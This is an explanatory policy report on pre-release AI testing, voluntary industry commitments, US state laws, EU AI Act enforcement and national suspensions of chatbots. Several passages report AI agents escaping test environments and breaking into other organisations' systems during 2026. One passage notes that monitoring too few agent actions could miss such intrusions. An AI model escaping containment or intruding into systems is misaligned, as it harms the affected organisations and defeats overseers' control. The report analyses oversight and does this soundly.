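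3. They share what they learn with the developer, which can then improve the product voluntarily.
4. The developer decides whether and when to release the model, and CAISI may test it again afterwards.

Removing the safeguards matters because a normal model would refuse many of the questions. If an evaluator asks how to disable a power station's control system and the model refuses, the evaluator learns very little about what information the model could provide. Someone who later gets around the refusal, or steals the weights, could obtain that information.

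CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased. The announcement sets no minimum testing period, so a developer could presumably hand over a model shortly before launch.

Confidentiality makes developers more willing to take part, since they are showing a government body their most valuable unreleased product. Some of the tests also have to be secret, because a good set of questions about biological weapons would help someone build one. But the public mostly has to take the results on trust. A count of evaluations does not show how many found a serious problem or what the developer did about it.

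Suppose CAISI finds that a new model can plan and carry out most of an attack on a water company. The developer adds a filter, and CAISI's evaluators get past it in an afternoon. They can tell the developer and urge it to wait, but the agreement as announced gives them no power to stop the release. If an attack followed, investigators and courts would want to know why the developer had ignored a government warning, but that gives it a practical reason to listen only if it expects the warning to become known.

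### The review framework of 2026

In June 2026 Trump added a second route for testing before release, through an executive order. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. He called off a planned signing on 21 May because he worried that the order would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

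The version Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. The NSA runs classified benchmarks as part of the process, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order also explicitly states that it gives no authority to require a licence, permit or clearance for a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

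JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticised the order for leaving review up to the companies. A voluntary review can still affect what companies do. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

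Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government may have good reasons to hide the benchmarks. It is less clear why it also had to hide the procedure, which outsiders need to tell whether a company has followed it.

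Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation and cannot forbid a release. In 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published their results. The two differ mainly in capacity. Sanger describes the British institute as far larger and more powerful, and CAISI as a minor participant in recent American debates. A larger staff can find more problems in the same few weeks, but in both countries the developer decides what to do about them.

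### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 followed a summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Trump signed the one-page document with Amodei, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia. He called it "morally binding".

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

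- internal controls that monitor its models in training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

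The Accord went little further than what leading developers had already promised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said they would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sanger wrote that the Accord committed companies to embedding outside experts with the power to blow the whistle, but the published commitments don't include that. Auditors who work inside a company see much more than those who visit occasionally.

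National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the Accord carries no penalties and that no federal agency supervises compliance. The companies choose and presumably pay their own auditors, and the Accord does not settle what an auditor must test. Auditors check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company intends its monitoring system to review one in a hundred of its agents' actions, and the auditor confirms that it does, the company passes, even if that is too few to catch an agent breaking into somebody's network.

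Financial audits work better than these audits partly because accountants share detailed standards. The signatories promised to meet regularly to write such standards for AI, so the audits could become more demanding. Wang and colleagues had recommended public reporting, but under the four commitments the auditor's findings go to the board, and the signatories did not promise to publish them.

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic and other companies, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known voluntary pledges alone "would not be enough". The best reply is that the Accord has more force than it appears to. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which pursues companies for deceiving the public, could punish a signatory for breaking its public promises.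 It also argues for letting companies choose their auditors instead of having the government license them, because licensing could slow innovation.

The FTC would have an easier case on specific promises than on vague ones. If a company says it has hired an independent auditor and it has not, the statement is false. If it says its controls are "robust" and an agent escapes anyway, its lawyers can argue that even robust controls sometimes fail. The commission would also have to be willing to bring the case.

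The promise to meet could matter more than the audits. Amodei had called for developers to slow down together, but warned that this might break antitrust law without a narrow waiver from the government. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the Accord may work as the waiver Amodei wanted. The president's signature on it might discourage federal officials from suing, but it is much less clear that the Accord would protect the companies from private plaintiffs, since it is not a statute.

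### Anthropic's signature and the months since

Anthropic signed the Accord four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld its exclusion from Pentagon work. The administration was accepting safety promises from a company that it also considered a danger to the military's supply chain. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Accord covers how a developer controls its own models and does not limit what customers do with them. Anthropic could sign without giving up either of its restrictions, and the Pentagon did not have to accept those restrictions.

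On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. One of its four leaders is Emil Michael, who ran the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic. Another is Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Ferguson is the official with the best chance of enforcing the Accord. Helping to run the administration's AI policy could make him more interested in enforcement, or more reluctant to embarrass companies his colleagues are working with.

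The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They also "will aim to" have their independent board committees meet by then to review compliance.

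The dates improve on the September text because anyone can check whether a company has announced an auditor by New Year. The commitment on board meetings is weaker, since a company that aimed to hold one but did not has arguably kept its word. The White House has set no penalty for missing any of the dates.

### Which promises became law

American states have made some of these promises legal requirements. California was first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has added safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring.

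| Voluntary promise | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing severe risks | Law in California and New York |
| Tell the government about serious safety incidents | Law in California and New York |
| Let outsiders audit safety practices | Law in Illinois |
| Protect model weights | California requires large developers to describe how they do it |
| Give the government access before release | Still voluntary |
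| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Still voluntary as a general rule |

California's statute fixes a central weakness of the Seoul commitments by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, while New York requires reports within 72 hours.

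But the developer still writes its own framework and can change it. If it makes a significant change, California requires it to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise like Anthropic's pledge to pause without breaking the law, as long as it published the change and its reasons on time.

The legislatures mostly adopted the promises that are easiest to verify. A court can determine whether a company published a document or reported an incident on time. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release requires technical judgment that few regulators have, and a mistake in either direction could do serious harm. That is a reason to be cautious about giving officials a veto, but developers can also misjudge the danger, and they have a financial interest in the decision.

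The Accord says that writing its four layers into law may make sense "over time". California has already passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the Accord's principles. Federal legislation could also remove duties. Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft from June that would create a national framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. If Congress blocked the frontier statutes before passing equivalent duties, developers would again be answerable mainly for their voluntary promises.

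## The EU's code of practice: negotiation with a law behind it

The European Union also asked AI developers to sign a voluntary document about safety, but it had already passed a law that applies to those who refuse. The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Their developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

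The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the leading models passed some time ago. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. But the article does not specify how much testing is required or what level of risk is acceptable.

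The code of practice supplies those details, and a developer that signs it can show compliance with the Act by following the code. A developer that doesn't sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It has the same duties as one that signs, unlike a company that stayed out of the White House commitments.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Act also lets the Commission consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. A company that complies with the Act in its own way cannot be sure that the Commission will accept its approach. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the code serves only until European technical standards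 exist.

### Drafting the code

The Commission had independent experts write the code. In autumn 2024 it appointed chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The group writing the safety chapter worked on it for nine months, according to a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute. More than 1,000 participants contributed, including developers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

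The chairs did not need any company's agreement to the text, but the code would have been of little use if no major developer had signed it. This gave the large developers some influence over the wording. Google and Meta complained publicly in early 2025 that the drafts went beyond the Act, and Google objected in particular to compulsory testing by outsiders.

The third draft, which the European Commission (2025) published in March, left out key performance indicators (specific measures of how well a signatory keeps each commitment). It told participants not to expect any in the final version and strengthened the reporting duties instead. The number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 16 in that draft to ten in the final text, partly because the chairs merged some instead of removing them. The final text still requires outside testing, but a developer can skip it if the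 model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

Some lawmakers also pushed for a stricter code. In March, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Under the final text, developers are supposed to consider those risks when they look for systemic ones, but the list of risks they must always assess has only four entries. Hundreds of people commented on each draft, so it is difficult to attribute any one change to a particular group, though the exceptions to outside testing do fit what the companies wanted.

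### What the safety and security chapter requires

Only developers of models with systemic risk need the safety and security chapter. Suppose one of them has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the final text, which the European Commission (2025) published on 10 July 2025, the developer would go through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a framework that explains how it will assess and control risks, and gives a copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
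2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It then describes how each could happen, such as an amateur using the model to break into a hospital's network.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators as well.
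4. It compares the results with acceptance criteria that it has set in advance. These divide a risk into levels, such as "helps an expert work faster" and "breaks into a well-defended network alone", with a safety margin in case the tests understate what the model can do. The developer may proceed only if the risk is acceptable.
5. It adds safeguards, such as filters or a limited release, and protects the model's weights from outside thieves and its own staff.
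6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, including its reasons for going ahead, normally by the time of release.
7. It monitors the model afterwards and reports serious incidents.

The time limit for a first incident report depends on the harm. A developer has two days if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents badly may report long after the incident and still meet the deadline.

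The fourth step is the most important. As in the Seoul commitments of 2024, the developer still decides which risks are acceptable, but it must now justify the decision to a regulator that can demand changes. The chapter also says that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. If other developers start using a much better test for cyberattacks, for example, a signatory will have trouble defending its old one.

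The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce a risk.

### Signing, signing in part and refusing

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The safety chapter resembled frameworks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already published. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. It presumably preferred signing to having to argue from scratch that it complied with the Act.

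xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. It therefore has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter asks for more work than the other two, but a promise about copyright may be riskier for a company that expects lawsuits over its training data.

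Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* summarises Meta's argument as a claim that the rules stifle innovation. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026 either, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

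Whether a company signed the code has had few visible consequences so far. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a penalty against Meta or xAI under these rules, and the two companies closest to a formal investigation, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed in full. This is understandable because the Commission enforces the Act rather than the code, and signing does not protect a company that fails to keep its commitments. Informal cooperation may help a company more, since some of the Commission's first formal requests went only to companies that had not taken part in earlier talks.

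### The powers in force since August 2026

Developers had a year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. That year ended on 2 August 2026. (Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027.) The Commission can now:

- demand documents and information from a developer, under Article 91 of the Act;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, under Article 92;
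- require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under Article 93;
- fine a developer under Article 101.

Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

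A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. Losing the European market might cost it more. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model even before release, but the Act does not make developers wait for approval.

A company also has some protection from a hasty decision. Under a regulation in force since 10 August, a company can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to the preliminary findings before any fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Anthropic had no comparable opportunity before the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

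The Commission first used its powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that it had asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Separate requests covered copyright and training data.

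Sources disagree on when the requests were sent and how many companies received them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably wrong because Euractiv's report appeared three days earlier. Euractiv counted more than 30 recipients of the copyright requests alone. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later put the numbers at about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among them.

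The documents were titled "Simple request for information", as Mätzler notes, but the companies had to answer. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not responding. A false or misleading answer can also lead to a fine, according to Mondaq.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The Commission soon had specific events to ask about. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models entered the systems of three organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

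In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought these insufficient.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen said that both had reported incidents as the Act requires. But she admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases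 from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This limits what an incident reporting rule can do, because developers cannot report events they have not noticed.

The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

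The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this means the Commission cannot act on the incidents. A Commission official answered in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Act does not apply during a test, but does apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

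The second argument has some support in the Act, because Article 55 covers systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The first makes practical sense but has less clear support in the text. The exemption would also be of little help to a company testing a model that was already on sale. If the companies win, the Act would be weakest when a model is new and testers have removed many of its safeguards. If the Commission wins on its broadest argument, developers may fairly complain that the exemption disappears whenever an experiment goes wrong.

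By signing the code, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The Commission can cite that promise as evidence of what careful developers do, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities the Act exempts.

### No rule on military use

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exception, in Article 2(3), applies regardless of who does the work, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. The main legal reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

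Suppose a European army buys a commercial model and builds it into a system that picks targets. The developer still has to meet the Act's requirements for the model it sells to the public, including an assessment of whether it could help with cyberattacks or escape human control. But the army's targeting system is exempt, and neither the Act nor the code requires a person to approve each target. An intelligence agency that uses the model to search bulk data on residents is exempt in the same way. If the police used that system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act would apply to their use.

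A developer that sold only to armed forces could probably keep its whole product outside the Act. (The exemption mentions AI systems and not models, so lawyers could argue about the model itself.)

The code also contains safety commitments but no usage terms. Anthropic signed it, but the code would not help the company enforce either of its two limits, even on a European defence ministry. A developer that wants such a limit in Europe has to negotiate it in a contract or hope that national law contains one.

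### Whether developers mark their own work

Critics who think the code is too weak focus on how much it leaves to developers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that companies still partly define what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

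Two developers could follow every step of the code, test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable. One might rule out a model that gives any help to an amateur hacker, while the other might rule out only a model that can on its own attack a large company.

The best reply is that nobody yet knows how to write a good fixed threshold for most of these risks. A number written into the code in July 2025 would probably look wrong by now, either because models had improved or better tests had replaced the one it relied on. The code instead requires each company to explain its own threshold, and the AI Office can reject the explanation or run its own tests on the model.

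That reply depends on the AI Office having enough people to check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. If the safety team were split evenly among the ten or so companies that received the safety requests, each would get fewer than four people, and some of these companies release several models a year.

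The European Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. It also has a panel of 60 independent experts and a channel for whistleblowers, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers may be especially useful because they can reveal a bad decision that the company's own report leaves out.

### The burden on developers

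Other critics think the rules are too demanding. ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act* recounts that companies asked for a moratorium on the Act in 2025 under the slogan "Stop the Clock", but the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule. Compliance takes engineers' and lawyers' time, and a developer might delay a product in Europe or never offer it there. Kaplan complains more specifically that the code goes beyond the Act. If he is right, unelected experts wrote duties that the legislature had not approved, and companies signed the code mainly to avoid trouble with the regulator.

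The reply is that the safety chapter concerns only a handful of companies, most of which already ran similar tests and can afford them. A company that thinks the code goes beyond the Act can also comply with the Act in another way, as Meta has chosen to do. This is a real choice only if the Commission accepts reasonable alternatives, and no public decision yet shows whether it will.

American companies can also respond to the burden by seeking help from Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Bloomberg expects investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. The law gives the Commission strong powers, but it may hesitate to use them if doing so would lead to a trade dispute,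 and developers know this when they decide how seriously to take its requests.

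## Suspensions lifted after the company changed its product

National regulators have been quicker than the European Commission to cut off chatbots, using privacy and online content laws that are not specific to AI. The companies behind ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok each changed their product or promised to, and users got the service back within three months.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT had a data breach affecting users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order against OpenAI. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the order took effect immediately and would last until ChatGPT complied with privacy rules.

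The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which lets a regulator temporarily limit a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so in practice the order took ChatGPT offline in Italy. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the Garante's complaints besides the breach included a lack of information for the people whose data OpenAI collected and an insufficient legal basis for using that data to train its models.

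OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting, and its managers spoke to the commissioners by video two days later. It then wrote twice, offering to cooperate and asking for an end to the ban. The Garante replied with Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), an order containing nine measures. OpenAI had to complete seven of them by 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it uses personal data in training, including data about people who have never used ChatGPT;
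- let those people object to this use;
- let people correct false statements about them, or have their data erased if correction is technically impossible;
- show its privacy notice to new users before they register, and to existing users when they return;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" (a ground that can allow processing without consent);
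- let users object to such training if it chose legitimate interest;
- ask users their age and turn away anyone who gave an age under 18.

The other two measures were due after the date when ChatGPT could return. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan by 31 May for proper age verification, which had to start by the end of September. The Garante evidently did not expect the first age check to stop a child who typed a false birth date.

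ChatGPT returned two days before the deadline, as Blitz Quotidiano's *ChatGpt è tornata, di nuovo disponibile in Italia* reported. OpenAI had added an opt-out form and expanded its privacy policy, which it made accessible from the sign-up page. Privacy Laws & Business says that OpenAI responded to "many" of the objections and applied the changes across Europe.

The first check was OpenAI's own account of what it had done, which the Garante had requested by 30 April. The Garante kept its investigation open when the service returned. It adopted another decision in the case on 2 November 2024, 18 months after Italians had regained access (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024).

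### South Korea and DeepSeek

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, chose a milder measure against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot launched there in January 2025. The commission concluded that DeepSeek would need considerable time to comply with the country's Personal Information Protection Act and recommended a temporary suspension. DeepSeek agreed, and its app was removed from Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek* calls the measure an order, but the company's agreement suggests that the commission did not have to compel the suspension.

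The suspension stopped only new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, although the commission advised them not to enter personal information. ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) noted that DeepSeek's website also stayed open. Downloads could resume once the app complied with Korean data protection law.

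The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent personal information to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. It had also sent the text of users' prompts, along with information about their devices and networks, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. DeepSeek told the commission that it had done this to improve the user experience and that it had blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *S Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*.

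Downloads resumed on 28 April. DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and released a Korean version, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the company accepted only part of the commission's recommendations. The commission had at least inspected the service before new users could download it again. Digital Policy Alert dates the end of the case to 27 November 2025.

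### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

In late December 2025 xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, its chatbot on the social media platform X. Within days, people were using it to make realistic sexualised images of real women and girls. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, estimated that users generated at least 6,700 sexual images between 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026).

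Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding technical and moderation safeguards. X replied on 7 and 9 January with measures that relied mainly on users reporting bad images. According to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026), the regulator said this failed to address the risks in the tool's design. The objection is sound, because a victim usually has to find an image before she can report it, and by then other people may have copied it.

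Malaysia's regulator blocked Grok on 11 January, citing likely violations of laws including Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act. It would restore access once X and xAI had effective safeguards, particularly against images of women and children.

Indonesia had blocked Grok the day before. Its communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that forbids online services to contain, "facilitate" or spread illegal material, according to VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok*. The word "facilitate" is useful against an image generator because the developer can say that users make the pictures. The ministry also summoned X to explain how it would prevent further misuse. The Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January. In *Grok*, a commentary published by a research school in Singapore, Trajano (2026) describes all three bans as "conditional and corrective".

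Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after a meeting with X. According to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), the regulator acted on X's confirmation that the required measures were in place, and promised continuous monitoring. The published statement did not mention any test by the regulator, though officials could have tested Grok simply by asking it for forbidden images.

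The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reported that Indonesia announced on 1 February that it would conditionally allow Grok to return. X had written to the minister promising stronger technical safeguards, restricted access to some features, stricter internal policies and procedures for handling incidents. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes an official calling the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". The ministry said it would keep verifying the measures and block Grok again if it found violations.

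xAI did change the product. It restricted the undressing feature first to paying subscribers, and then for all users in places where such images are illegal. But AI Forensics found that people could still get around the restrictions, according to The Next Web. Three days after Malaysia restored access, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced Grok's risks, which it announced in European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

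It is hard to tell how much the two blocks achieved, because Britain's media regulator was investigating X at the same time and India had reportedly threatened to remove X's protection from liability for what users post. Within two weeks, X went from relying on user reports to confirming new safeguards, and the Malaysian block was only one of several reasons to do so.

The suspensions differed in how long they lasted, what they cut off and what evidence the regulator had when it lifted them.

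| Suspension | Days from suspension to return | What users lost | What the regulator had at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 29 | The whole service | OpenAI's account of the measures it had taken |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | 72 | New downloads of the app | Findings from its own inspection, and a revised privacy policy |
| Grok in Malaysia | 12 | Access to Grok | X's confirmation that safeguards were in place |
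| Grok in Indonesia | 22 | Access to Grok | A letter setting out X's plans |

### Bans on government devices

Australia and Taiwan also acted against DeepSeek in early 2025, banning it from government devices for security reasons. Neither sought changes to the product or set conditions for lifting the ban. People in both countries could still use DeepSeek privately.

These bans address a different concern, that a Chinese company could have to hand over data to the Chinese state. Rewriting its privacy policy or no longer sending prompts to another firm would do little to ease that concern, because DeepSeek can't easily stop being subject to Chinese law. The simplest way for a ministry to avoid the risk is to remove the app.

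A device ban, such as one on DeepSeek, also needs no cooperation from the developer. It works as long as officials delete the app and don't reinstall it. If a company ignores a market suspension, the suspension may still protect people from a harmful product, but the company makes no promise and the public goes without the service. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic resembled a conditional suspension in that the company knew how to avoid it, but the condition was to drop two limits on use.

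DeepSeek therefore faced both kinds of measure within weeks. South Korea's privacy regulator wanted the company to handle Koreans' data differently, and partly succeeded. Australia and Taiwan wanted to keep DeepSeek away from official information, and did not need to negotiate with the company to do so.

### Why the companies agreed

Every regulator that got changes had identified a fault the company could fix. OpenAI could put a privacy notice on its sign-up page, DeepSeek could stop a data transfer, and xAI could restrict a feature. None of these fixes required a company to abandon its main product or train a new model.

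Language models produce false statements about people that developers often can't reliably correct, so the Garante's order allowed erasure where correction was impossible. The Garante also left its wider investigation of OpenAI open. If it had made ChatGPT's return depend on removing every Italian's data from the trained model, OpenAI might have had to retrain the model or stay out of Italy. A short suspension is therefore much better at changing notices, settings and filters than at changing how a company builds its models.

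Italy also published the most precise conditions, such as a link on the registration page, so OpenAI could tell when it had done enough and anyone could check. Indonesia and Malaysia publicly demanded effective safeguards without defining them. Their suspensions ended sooner, so a quick settlement does not require a detailed list, but outsiders had less to check afterwards. Malaysians learned that X had implemented "the required security measures", but the announcement did not describe them.

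The company must also want to return to the market. OpenAI contacted the Garante within four days of the order. Italy had more leverage than its own market gave it, because the same privacy law applies throughout the EU and other regulators could have copied the order. DeepSeek's motives are less clear, but it accepted the Korean recommendation voluntarily, and a Korean official said the commission had not confirmed that the company had done the same in any other country.

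The company returned in every case, so these suspensions cannot show how often a company would rather leave than comply. A developer might leave if it earned little in the country or if the regulator demanded something expensive.

### Ways around a suspension

A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Jakarta appear to be in another country, so a national block mostly stops people who don't know how to use one or don't bother. Trajano warns that national bans can lead users to circumvent them, or can push harmful content into less regulated spaces. Circumvention also reduces the company's losses, since its most determined customers can stay. But a business that wants new users or local advertisers has a reason to reach an agreement with the government. In South Korea people did not need a VPN, because the website was still available.

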